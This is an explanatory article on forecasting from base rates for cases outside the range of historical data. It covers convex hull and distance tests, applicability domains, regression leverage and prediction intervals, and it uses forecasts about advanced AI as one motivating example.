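# Extrapolating base-rate models to cases outside the range of historical data

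## Base rates and cases unlike any on record

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 80 of the 1,000 loans in a lender's files ended in default, the base rate is 8 per cent, and the simplest forecast is that the next applicant has an 8 per cent chance of defaulting. Insurers, doctors and engineers often reason this way. The method is harder to justify when the target case, the one the forecaster is asking about, is unlike any in the reference class. Whether past cases can support a forecast about such a case is an old question in statistics and philosophy, and advanced artificial intelligence has made it a practical one.

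### From counting to modelling

Most lenders would want to know more about the applicant. Suppose she is self-employed, and 30 of the 200 loans to self-employed borrowers failed. The base rate is now 15 per cent. Suppose she is also a florist under thirty, and the files hold two such borrowers, both of whom repaid. The base rate is now zero, but two loans are too few to make that estimate credible. A narrower class resembles the applicant more closely but holds fewer cases, and a class of people identical to her in every respect holds none. Classes also overlap. If she owns her home, and home owners default 4 per cent of the time, the lender has to choose between 15 and 4 per cent, and may have too few self-employed home owners on file to settle the choice. Philosophers call this difficulty in choosing a class the reference class problem.

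Other borrowers' outcomes might help predict one borrower's because, as a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests in *Meta question here*, things that share visible attributes also tend to share invisible ones, and the invisible ones drive what happens. The same comment gives an awkward example. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, shares a visible attribute with religious afterlives and the alchemists' elixir, which is that people believe it leads to a very long life. A forecaster who groups by that attribute will predict that cryonics will fail. The prediction may be right, but a shared belief is weak evidence that the underlying mechanisms are alike.

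Statisticians make the grouping explicit by describing each case with features, which are recorded attributes such as income, age or occupation. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) notes that when many past cases match the target on every feature, a forecaster can average their outcomes without assuming anything about how features relate to outcomes. When few or none match, she needs a model. A base-rate model, in the broad sense, is any rule that turns the outcomes of past cases into a forecast for a new one.

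Regression is the most familiar such rule. The forecaster writes the outcome as a formula, such as a + b × income + c × age, chooses a, b and c to fit the past outcomes as closely as possible, and then puts in the target's income and age. Every past case contributes to the result, including cases quite unlike the target, because the forecaster uses all of them to choose a, b and c.

Similarity weighting still averages past outcomes but lets a case belong to the reference class by degrees. Each past case has a weight w, which shrinks as its features move away from the target's, and the forecast is the weighted average of the past outcomes y, Σwy ÷ Σw. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and only the closest one defaulted, the forecast is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60 per cent, where a plain count would give 33 per cent. An ordinary base rate gives every case inside the class a weight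 of 1 and every case outside it a weight of 0. Linear regression is similar. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) describes its prediction as a sum of the past outcomes, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the features. Those numbers can be negative, however, which similarity weights normally are not.

### Inside and outside the data

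With one feature, past cases are points on a line, and their convex hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. With two, each case can be pictured as a pin on a board. A house, for example, is placed horizontally by its floor area and vertically by its age. A rubber band stretched around all the pins encloses the convex hull. For three features, King and Zeng compare the hull to shrink wrap. For any number of features, the convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the cases. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

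Interpolation is forecasting for a target inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation is forecasting for a target outside it. With one feature, it is easy to check whether a target is within the range of the data. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) remark in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* that ecologists and statisticians learn early in their training to be wary of going past that range. The range is harder to define with several features. For example, if the large houses in the files are all old and the small ones all new, the data points form a narrow diagonal strip. A large new house then falls outside the hull, even though many houses match it in area and many others match it in age.

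A model will produce forecasts outside the range of its data without any error in the arithmetic. King and Zeng take a linear model in which one more year of education goes with an extra $1,000 of annual income. The same model predicts an extra $50,000 for fifty more years of education. They worry less about such absurd forecasts than about less extreme ones, which still look reasonable but already depend more on the choice of formula than on the data.

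The support consists of the feature values that the process behind the past cases could have produced, whether or not it has done so yet. If a shoe shop has sold ten pairs, in sizes 38 to 43, size 46 is outside the hull but inside the support, because further sales will eventually include it. In a primary school with pupils aged 5 to 11 and staff aged 20 to 65, age 15 is inside the hull but outside the support, because the school will never have fifteen-year-olds, however many years of registers are added. King and Zeng still prefer the hull as a working criterion, because estimating the support from a sample is difficult or infeasible with more than a few features.

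A model can predict a case well even when the case falls outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about a hundred features a new case almost never falls inside, since the number of past cases needed to enclose it grows exponentially with the number of features. Image-recognition systems therefore extrapolate nearly all the time, often with excellent results. This is a good reason not to use the hull to judge accuracy when there are many features. It is less reassuring for forecasts of a truly new kind of case, because the test images in their experiments came from the same standard collections as the training images, so the process that produced the training images could clearly produce the test images too.

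### How a case can be novel

The simplest kind of new case has a recorded feature whose value lies outside the range of the data. An ice-cream seller with records for days of 15 to 30 degrees may want to predict sales at 42. Sales have risen with every degree so far, but at 42 people may stay indoors. Bartley and colleagues show a similar problem in American lakes, where chlorophyll rises with phosphorus. A straight line (with both on logarithmic scales) fits the middle of the range well but fits poorly towards the extremes, and the good fit in the middle gave no sign of this.

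A target can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a driver has driven in snow by day and on clear roads by day and by night, but never in snow at night. If snow and darkness are each coded as 0 or 1, her past drives occupy three corners of a square. Their hull is a triangle, and a snowy night is the fourth corner, outside it. Someone who checks one feature at a time can easily miss such gaps. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, projected a model of an Australian shrub onto the climates of the rest of the world. Of the 10,785 places where every climate variable lay within its recorded range, 6,617 had combinations of values that departed from the correlations in the original data. In King and Zeng's data on countries, an autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside the hull because no autocracy on record was similar enough to Canada in other respects.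 An autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside because there had been autocracies much like it.

Sometimes the case being predicted has a feature that no past case had. Suppose a landlord predicts electricity bills from the size of the flat and the number of tenants, then lets a flat to his first tenant with an electric car. He can add "owns an electric car" to his formula, but the entry for every past tenant is zero, so any figure for the car's effect, whether 5 pounds a month or 500, fits the old bills equally well. If he never thinks to add the feature, he is worse off, because the new tenant then looks ordinary. The tenant lies inside the convex hull of the past data, which is based only on the recorded features.

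A base-rate model can fail even on a case with ordinary features if those features now lead to different outcomes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call this changed relation concept shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes an example from lending, where the same borrower may pose a different risk after the interest rate on loans changes.

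Covariate shift is the milder condition in which the distribution of the features, P(x), is different for the target, but the probability of each outcome given the features, P(y | x), is the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the rule for what counts as a cat is the same. Machine learning researchers use "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with a spam filter that fails on spam of a new form.

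The two conditions are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* treats a general rise in wages as covariate shift, because applicants' incomes are higher than they used to be. But if a borrower's reliability depends on how her income compares with prices or with other people's incomes, a given salary also means less than it did, and the relation has changed as well. The distinction matters because under covariate shift the old relation still holds, and the difficulty is to know it well enough where the target lies, whereas there is no general defence against a changed relation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation, and that any remedy needs further learning, possibly from new examples with known outcomes. Such examples do not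 exist for the first case of its kind. When the distribution of features and the relation change together, Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard the problem as impossible to solve for the time being. For a target outside the support, nobody can check from the record whether the relation has stayed the same, so calling the situation covariate shift is an assumption.

Last, the outcome itself may be larger than any on record. A riverside pub has marked flood heights on its wall for sixty years, and the highest mark is at 1.4 metres. The base rate of floods above that mark is zero, because the top mark is by definition the highest flood so far. Next winter may still bring a higher flood, even if it resembles earlier winters in every recorded feature.

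### Why advanced AI raises the question

People suspect that advanced AI would be new in several of these ways at once. A system that could do most intellectual work better than people would have a feature no earlier technology had, and human extinction, which some researchers fear from it, would be larger than any disaster in the historical record. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) opens with an exchange about the "takeoff" of artificial general intelligence, a rapid rise in the abilities of machines that match people in all areas. One side holds that because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view, which originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar past cases. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He also distinguishes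 reference classes from analogies, which need fewer cases and less similarity between them. His example of an analogy is a forecaster torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. Forecasters have many past technologies to count, but very few new intelligent species.

The underlying question in that dispute is whether a forecaster can responsibly conclude anything from past cases about a target that resembles none of them. She can usually get a number, as the example of fifty years of education shows. It is harder to tell how much of the number comes from the record and how much from an assumption she supplied, and then whether she has any grounds for that assumption.

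### Ten past technologies and an eleventh

A small example with invented figures can show what different methods predict. It has ten past technologies, each with a score on a single feature, x, and a rate of serious accidents, y, in per cent.

| Technology | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature score x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
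| Serious-accident rate y (%) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

An eleventh technology scores x = 20. Nobody has used it yet, and the forecaster knows nothing else about it. What rate of serious accidents should she expect?

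## How to tell whether a case lies outside the data

The eleventh technology scores 20 on a feature that has never exceeded 10, so it lies outside the data. With six or sixty features, it is harder to see whether a case does, and a forecaster needs a test. The usual tests compare the target's features with those of past cases and return either a yes or no or a measure of distance. They don't use the outcomes. King and Zeng consider this an advantage because the same check works for every outcome a forecaster might want to predict and nearly any model she might fit.

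### Ranges and hulls

The simplest test is a range check, which asks whether the target's value for each feature lies between the lowest and highest recorded values. The ten technologies have scores from 1 to 10, so a score of 20 fails. Because the check takes one feature at a time, it misses unfamiliar combinations such as the driver's snowy night.

The convex hull test identifies such combinations. A target lies in the hull if the forecaster can reproduce it as a weighted average of past cases, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a technology scoring 5.5, she can give technologies that score 5 and 6 a weight of one half each. For a score of 20, no weights work, since an average of numbers up to 10 cannot exceed 10. The snowy night is coded (1, 1), for snow and darkness, and the past drives are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the snowy daytime drive has a 1 for snow and only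 the clear night drive has a 1 for darkness, so each would need a weight of 1. The weights would then add up to at least 2, so the target lies outside the hull.

With more features, she can have a computer check the same conditions using a linear programme, which searches for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. She only wants to know whether a solution exists, so there is no quantity to minimise, as there usually is in a linear programme. For k features there are k + 1 equations, one for each feature and one that makes the weights add up to one. King and Zeng worked out this version because the obvious method, constructing the hull and then locating the target, is infeasible in practice. With n cases the hull can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which is 10^15 for 1,000 cases and ten features. The linear programme finishes in seconds because it doesn't construct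 the hull.

### Counting the cases nearby

A target inside the hull can still be far from every past case, as when the cases form a ring and the target is in the middle. King and Zeng therefore pair the hull test with a distance proposed by the statistician J. C. Gower. For each feature, the forecaster takes the absolute difference between two cases and divides it by the feature's range in the data, then averages the results over all features. Suppose a lender's files cover incomes from 20,000 to 120,000 and ages from 20 to 70. Two borrowers who differ by 10,000 in income and 15 years in age are 0.1 and 0.3 apart on the two features, so their Gower distance is 0.2. A target more than 1 away from even one past case must lie outside the hull. The eleventh technology is 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1, away from the closest of the ten.

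King and Zeng suggest counting the past cases that lie within one "geometric variability" of the target, which is roughly the average distance between pairs of past cases. They treat the count as the number of relevant observations, and advise giving the other cases less weight, or dropping them, unless the analyst is certain of her model. For the ten technologies, the average distance is 0.41. Eight of them lie within that distance of a case scoring 5.5, and none lies within that distance of a case scoring 20. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and King and Zeng accept that others may prefer a looser or stricter one.

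Density methods let the radius vary instead. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that materials scientists use to check models of atoms and molecules. The analyst finds the k past cases closest to the target and the volume V of the smallest sphere centered on the target that contains them. With M past cases in all, the density is (k − 1) ÷ (M × V). With a single feature, the sphere is a stretch of the line. The published method adapts k to each target, but this example fixes it at 3. The three technologies closest to 5.5 fit into a stretch of length 3, which gives a density of 2 ÷ 30, or 0.067. Around 20, the stretch must be 24 long to reach technologies 8, 9 and 10, and the density falls to 0.008. The density never reaches zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which a case counts as outside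 the data.

### Democracies turned into autocracies

King and Zeng applied the hull test and the Gower distance to the effects of democracy, which political scientists had studied for half a century. Each case in their data was one country in one year, described by its type of government, openness to trade, infant mortality, population density, the share of its people in the military and the effectiveness of its legislature. They took 1,775 country-years of full democracy and 4,039 of autocracy, and switched only the type of government in each to represent what would have happened in that country under the opposite form of government.

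Only 28.4 per cent of the switched cases fell inside the convex hull of the real ones. The share was 53.1 per cent for democracies turned into autocracies but only 17.6 per cent for autocracies turned into full democracies. The historical data therefore provide less evidence about what full democracy would do for existing autocracies, which is the question that matters to a government hoping to spread democracy. When King and Zeng made the smaller change of turning autocracies into partial democracies, 61.8 per cent of the switched cases fell inside the hull. Even then, an average of only 4.2 per cent of the data lay within a Gower distance of 0.1 of each of these cases.

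King and Zeng conclude that most estimates of the effects of democracy depend more on the analyst's model than on the data. They apply this conclusion to other researchers' work because some 20 recent articles used variables that overlapped with theirs. They did not repeat the test for each article, and they acknowledge that firmer conclusions would require doing so.

### The applicability domain

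Chemists made this kind of check a condition for using a model. They predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and a regulator may accept the prediction in place of a laboratory test. In 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. One of the principles calls for a defined domain of applicability, which is the region of feature space where a model's measured accuracy can be expected to hold. A developer therefore has to state which molecules the model is meant for as well as how accurate it is.

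The principle does not specify which test to use. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents a software library for chemists that includes eleven tests. These include range checks, the convex hull, nearest neighbours and leverage, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the data in a regression.

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) applies the idea from chemistry to environmental maps. Researchers often fit a model to soil or plant samples from a few regions and then use it to map the whole world. Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average. In cross-validation, the modeller divides the past cases into groups called folds, fits the model to all but one fold, measures its error on the fold left out, and repeats this for every fold.

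To find the area, the modeller rescales all features to have the same spread, then multiplies each by its importance in the fitted model so that less important features affect distances less. She then divides the distance from the target to the nearest past case by the average distance between pairs of past cases. Meyer and Pebesma call the result the dissimilarity index. An index of 0 means that the target is identical to a past case, and an index above 1 means that it is farther from its nearest past case than past cases are from one another on average.

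The modeller sets the cutoff using cross-validation. She computes the same index for each past case, but looks for the nearest neighbour only in the other folds. She has measured her model's error only at these distances, so a target beyond them is farther away than anything she has tested. Meyer and Pebesma tried several cutoffs on 972 simulated mapping tasks. With a cutoff that 95 per cent of past cases fell below, the true error for targets below the cutoff matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, while the error for targets above it was considerably higher. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the current default, which is the highest index among the past cases after removing outliers.

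If the forecaster hides one of the ten technologies at a time, each has a neighbour one point away. The average distance between pairs is 3.67 points, so the cutoff is 1 ÷ 3.67, or 0.27, and the area of applicability runs from 0 to 11. She could also hide technologies 1 to 5 together and then 6 to 10 together. Some hidden cases would then be five points from their nearest neighbour, and the area would extend to 15. But these cases are harder to predict, so her measured error would rise from about 0.8 to about 0.9 percentage points with a straight-line model. A value of 20 lies outside both areas.

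The choice of folds can matter far more on real maps. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, 2026) cite a world map of soil worms whose model explained 46 per cent of the variation when researchers hid points at random, and 19 per cent when they kept the hidden points apart from the rest. They recommend choosing folds so that the hidden cases are about as far from the remaining ones as the targets are from the past cases. A forecaster cannot do this when the target is unlike anything on record, because no past case is as far from the others.

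The table shows the test results for three possible scores, using the first choice of folds. Its last row is the number of past cases within the cutoff distance, a count that Schumacher and colleagues propose.

| Test | Score 5.5 | Score 10.5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check and convex hull | inside | outside | outside |
| Cases within the average Gower distance | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | none |
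| Density (three nearest cases) | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Dissimilarity index | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.73 |
| Area of applicability (index up to 0.27) | inside | inside | outside |
| Cases within the cutoff distance | 2 | 1 | none |

One test is whether a case falls outside the range of past cases, and another is how far it is from the nearest one. If the past cases are at whole numbers up to 10, a case at 10.5 is outside the range but as close to a past case as 5.5 is, so the two tests give different results. A case at 20 is outside the data by both tests.

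### When almost everything is outside

Balestriero and colleagues claim that a new case with many features almost never falls inside the hull. They base this partly on a theorem about cases spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new case will almost certainly fall inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2) ÷ d past cases, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. This threshold is about 670,000 cases for 50 features and about 11 trillion for 100.

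They found the same pattern in photographs. They used a trained neural network to extract features from a million training images and 100,000 test images, then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90 per cent with 10 of the network's features, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. The images and the network were the same each time, so the fall from 90 to 1 per cent is not evidence of how well the network recognises the images.

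Balestriero and colleagues show that real data can have this problem even when their features vary together, so that a few underlying quantities describe them. For example, a single number, the angle, describes each point on a circle, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the old ones. The relevant number is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which for a circle is two.

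The hull test is useless when there are more features than cases. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) explains that the hull then has no volume. For instance, two past cases with three features are two points in three-dimensional space, and their hull is the line segment between them. A new case will almost never fall exactly on that segment. Many historical comparisons have this problem because they involve a handful of past cases that differ in many ways.

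Barbiero and colleagues also point out that a target just outside the hull but close to past cases may be easier to predict than one in an empty region inside it. They still expect predictions outside the hull to be harder in most practical situations. When the hull and distance from past cases disagree, distance is the better guide, provided that it is measured on features that matter to the outcome. Meyer and Pebesma try to ensure this by weighting features by importance, but the weights come from the past cases. A feature that made no difference among those cases will get a weight near zero, even if it is the one that makes the target new.

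### Are the alarms false?

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that King and Zeng's two tests are too strict for many political science data sets. They ran the tests on artificial data that, by their account, carried no risk of bias from extrapolation. The tests often indicated extrapolation anyway, and did so more often when there were fewer cases per feature. They call this the n/k problem, where n is the number of cases and k is the number of features. If they are right, an analyst who follows the tests will abandon questions she could have answered with her data.

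King and Zeng (2009) replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that the objection relies on a different definition of extrapolation. On their reading, Sambanis and Michaelides count a target as safe if it lies within the support of the population from which the data came, and an analyst can seldom know that population. Suppose the recorded values of a feature are 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes that they come from a Poisson distribution, which gives some probability to every whole number from zero upwards, a target of 200 is within the support, though no data are near it. If she assumes a normal distribution, every number is within the support.

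They also reran the simulation and measured the distance from each case to its closest match in its comparison group. That distance grew as the number of cases fell and the number of features rose. On this account, the n/k problem reflects real sparsity in the data. Dividing each of ten features into ten bands gives ten billion combinations, and a thousand cases leave almost all of them empty.

King and Zeng concede that their tests may be too conservative for someone who knows the population and the form of the model. Sambanis and Michaelides are concerned with bias, which a forecast can avoid even when its target is far from the data, while King and Zeng are concerned with how much the forecast depends on the choice of model, which can be large even if the chosen model is right. So if a case fails the tests, that is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong, but good evidence that the data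 do not determine the forecast. For the eleventh technology, an appeal to the population would be hard to defend, because the forecaster would have to know what process generates technologies and that it can produce scores of 20, and the ten scores on record do not show this.

### How well the tests predict error

Schumacher and colleagues measured the link between distance and error using an invented variable whose true values they knew. They calculated it from climate records for 82,405 squares on a map of Europe, then fitted a model to its values at only 100 points. With randomly scattered points, the area of applicability covered 90.1 per cent of the map. The typical error was 0.044 inside the area and 0.10 over the whole map, which implies an error of roughly 0.3 in the remaining tenth. With clustered points, the distinction between inside and outside was still informative, but the contrast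 was smaller, with an error of 0.078 inside and 0.11 overall.

Within the area, they then grouped squares with similar dissimilarity indices, used cross-validation to predict each group's error, and compared the prediction with the true error. The index accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in error between groups for the random points and 40 per cent for the clustered ones. The number of past cases within the cutoff distance did better, at 74 and 71 per cent. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't show whether there is one similar past case or many, and a single one may be atypical.

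These figures probably overstate how well the tests work. The invented variable depended only on climate features available to the model, and Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker link where unrecorded causes matter. The percentages describe the average errors of groups, which are easier to predict than the error for one square. They also come only from squares inside the area, so they don't measure how fast errors grow far outside it, which matters most to a forecaster with a truly novel case.

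In chemistry and materials science, too, models of atomic forces tend to make larger errors where training data are sparse, Grasselli and colleagues report. In a related study they describe, models made larger errors on chemical groups that were less like the training data, and the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also less reliable. But Grasselli and colleagues caution that the strength of this link varies with the material and the model, and that measures of how well the data cover a case depend on how researchers choose to describe a molecule.

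### Features that nobody recorded

Every test depends on the list of features. Adding a feature can move a target out of the convex hull but never into it, because weights that reproduce the target on the longer list also reproduce it on the shorter one. The landlord's tenant with the electric car, for example, falls outside the hull only once the landlord adds a column for cars. A forecaster can therefore make almost any target look familiar by using few features, or novel by using many. King and Zeng accept this and say the analyst must settle the right features before running the test. Chemists face the same choice. Adamczyk and Staniszewski's library has more than 30 ways to turn a molecule into numbers, and the choice affects which molecules count as similar.

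Similar features do not guarantee similar outcomes either. Grasselli and colleagues mention "activity cliffs", pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different properties. A change in the relation between features and outcomes is worse, because even an exact match on every feature can then mislead. For example, the lender's applicants after a change in interest rates would pass every test. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that a model may also lack an important feature, in which case a distant region can look familiar on the features the model includes even though different relationships apply there.

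A twelfth technology with a score of 5 would also pass all of these tests. The fifth technology has the same score and an accident rate of 6 per cent. But if the new one can fail in a way that none of the ten could, and the score does not reflect this, its accident rate may be far from 6 per cent, and no calculation using the scores will show this.

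## What regression predicts far from the data

The tests show that the eleventh technology lies far from the other ten, but they don't forecast its rate of serious accidents, as regression does. The usual method, least squares, finds the straight line with the smallest total of squared errors over the past cases. For the ten technologies the line is y = 1.53 + 0.83x, so each extra point of score goes with a serious-accident rate 0.83 percentage points higher. At x = 20 the line gives 18.1 per cent, nearly twice the highest rate on record.

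### How the forecast leaves the record

Let x̄ and ȳ stand for the average score and the average accident rate, which are 5.5 and 6.1, and let Sxx stand for the sum of the squared deviations (x − x̄)², which is 82.5. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so its forecast for a target x₀ is ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄). The slope b is Σ(x − x̄)y ÷ Sxx. Putting this expression for b into the forecast turns it into a weighted sum of the past outcomes, where each case has the weight

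w = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(x − x̄) ÷ Sxx.

The table gives the weights for a target inside the data and for the eleventh technology.

| Technology | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a target at 8 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Weight for a target at 20 | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

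In both rows the weights add up to 1, apart from rounding, and the weighted average of the past scores equals the target's score. The convex hull test has the same two conditions and also requires that no weight be negative. Least squares doesn't have that requirement, and for a target outside the hull some of its weights are always negative. These negative weights allow the forecast to reach 18 per cent, whereas an average without them could never exceed 10 per cent, the highest rate on record.

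If technology 1 had an accident rate of 3 per cent instead of 2, the forecast for the eleventh technology would fall by 0.69 percentage points, because a higher rate at the low end flattens the regression line.

### Leverage

Suppose each past outcome scatters independently around a true straight line with variance σ². The variance of the forecast is then σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The cross terms in that sum cancel, because deviations from an average add up to zero, and this leaves

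h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² ÷ Sxx.

This number, called the leverage, is 0.10 at the average score of the ten technologies and 0.35 for the two with the lowest and highest scores. For a score of 20, it is 0.1 + 14.5² ÷ 82.5, or 2.65.

With several features, let X be a table with a first column of ones and one row for each of the n past cases, and let x₀ be the target's row written as a column. The leverage is h = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. Bartley and colleagues show that this equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the target is from the average past case, allowing for how the features vary together. An unusual combination of features can therefore give a case high leverage even when every feature is within its recorded range.

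In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten features of about 300 patients. They then used the statistical program JMP to search for the feature values with the highest predicted progression. Although the search stayed within the recorded range of each feature, it ended at a leverage of 8.62, when no real patient had a leverage above 0.18. The imaginary patient combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because the total includes LDL. Ash and colleagues often found such results when they searched for an extreme prediction without limiting leverage.

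A common threshold for flagging extrapolation, which goes back to the statistician R. Dennis Cook, is the largest leverage among the past cases. The eleventh technology's leverage is more than seven times that high. A target with leverage above the threshold must be outside the convex hull of the past cases, because leverage within the hull is highest at one of those cases. But a target can also be outside the hull and still fall below the threshold. For example, if four past cases form the corners of a square, the points with leverage equal to the threshold form the circle through those corners, and a target just beyond the middle of one side is outside the square but inside the circle.

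The largest leverage also depends heavily on the most unusual past case. If the record included one more technology, with a score of 19, the maximum would rise to 0.70. A target at 15 would then have a leverage of 0.37, well below the maximum, and would pass even though the nearest past case was four points away. Some analysts instead set the limit at two or three times the average leverage, which is the number of coefficients divided by n. *Determinants of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning*, a study of the proteins that coat nanoparticles, uses three times. For the ten technologies the average is 0.2, so a score of 10.5, with a leverage of 0.403, is just over the lower limit of 0.4 and well under the higher limit of 0.6.

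### The prediction interval

Leverage also determines the width of the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the new outcome with a stated probability:

forecast ± t × √(MSE × (1 + h)).

The mean squared error, MSE, estimates σ² by dividing the sum of the past cases' squared errors by n − 2. Here MSE is 0.503. Inside the bracket, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new outcome around the line, and h allows for error in the line. The multiplier t is 2.306 for a 95 per cent interval with ten cases. At x = 20 the formula gives 18.1 ± 3.1, or about 15 to 21 per cent.

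The interval at 20 is surprisingly narrow. The margin is 1.7 points at the centre of the data and less than doubles at 20, although the leverage is 26 times as high. The interval is narrow partly because the ten points lie close to the line, which keeps the MSE small, and partly because the formula has no term for the possibility that the relationship isn't linear.

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* therefore restricts the formula to values within the scope of the model, and requires a linear relationship and independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. Brunner (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, proves the formula by writing the new outcome as the same linear function plus a random error, so the proof assumes that the line holds at the target. Suppose that accident rates stop rising at a score of 10 and stay at about 10 per cent. The ten past cases and the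 interval of 15 to 21 per cent would be the same, but the interval would almost certainly miss the outcome at a score of 20. The 95 per cent is the probability that the interval contains the outcome if the straight line is right, and we can't tell from the record up to 10 whether it is right at 20.

Conn and colleagues simulated animal populations whose density depended on three habitat features, surveyed 45 plots, and fitted models that were given only two of the features. In the run they show in detail, with plots clustered around a base camp, the model overestimated the number of animals by 57 per cent. The overestimate fell to 16 per cent when they excluded places where the variance of the prediction was higher than at any surveyed place. This rule is a version of Cook's for models in which uncertainty doesn't depend on leverage alone. It also flagged most of the "unbelievable" predictions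 that two of their models made for ribbon seals along the southern edge of a study area in the Bering Sea. The rule can therefore identify bad predictions, but a prediction that passes may still be well off if the model lacks a feature.

### Penalising negative weights

A forecaster who distrusts the line can limit the negative weights. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) explain the risk of these weights in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*. Technology 1 is 4.5 points below the average score and 4.1 points below the average accident rate. On a straight line, with values measured from the averages, a negative weight on Technology 1 has the same effect as a positive weight on an imaginary technology that is as far above each average as Technology 1 is below it. If the true relation is a curve, such a technology need not exist, and the negative weight introduces an error.

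Their method chooses weights that minimise the sum of three quantities: the squared gap between the target's features and the weighted average of the past features, a multiple of the sum of squared weights (which limits random error), and a penalty on negative weights that is larger for cases far from the centre. The parameter γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0 the method can extrapolate as freely as ordinary regression, and at a very high γ it uses no negative weights at all. For the eleventh technology, nonnegative weights come closest to a score of 20 when all the weight is on technology 10, which gives a forecast of 10 per cent. Raising γ therefore moves the forecast from about 18 per cent towards 10.

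Arbour and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial cases with two features and a target outside their convex hull. When the true relation was linear, every increase in the penalty made the error larger. When it included a square and a product of the features, the error first fell and then rose as the penalty increased, so some extrapolation helped but too much did harm. The best γ therefore depends on the shape of the true relation outside the hull, which the forecaster doesn't know. They recommend testing sensitivity to γ by computing the forecast for the whole range of penalties and seeing how much it changes.

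Arbour and colleagues then applied this method to a trial of methadone and buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They wanted to estimate the difference in relapse rates between the two treatments for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, but the trial's 1,271 participants included too few of these women. With almost no penalty, the estimate matched linear regression and favoured methadone. As the penalty grew, the difference shrank towards zero, and in some settings it changed sign. Any conclusion about these women therefore depends largely on assuming linearity, and Arbour and colleagues advise caution until a trial includes more of them.

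### A feature with no variation in the past

A novel case can have ordinary leverage. The twelfth technology has a score of 5 and can fail in a way that none of the first ten could. Its leverage, calculated from the score alone, is 0.10, and the line gives 5.7 per cent with an interval of 4.0 to 7.4.

The forecaster can add a feature z for the new kind of failure, equal to 1 for the twelfth technology and 0 for the first ten, and fit the formula a + bx + cz. As with the landlord's electric car, every value of c fits the record equally well, so least squares does not determine c. In the matrix formula, XᵀX has no inverse because the column for z is all zeros, so the leverage of the new case is undefined.

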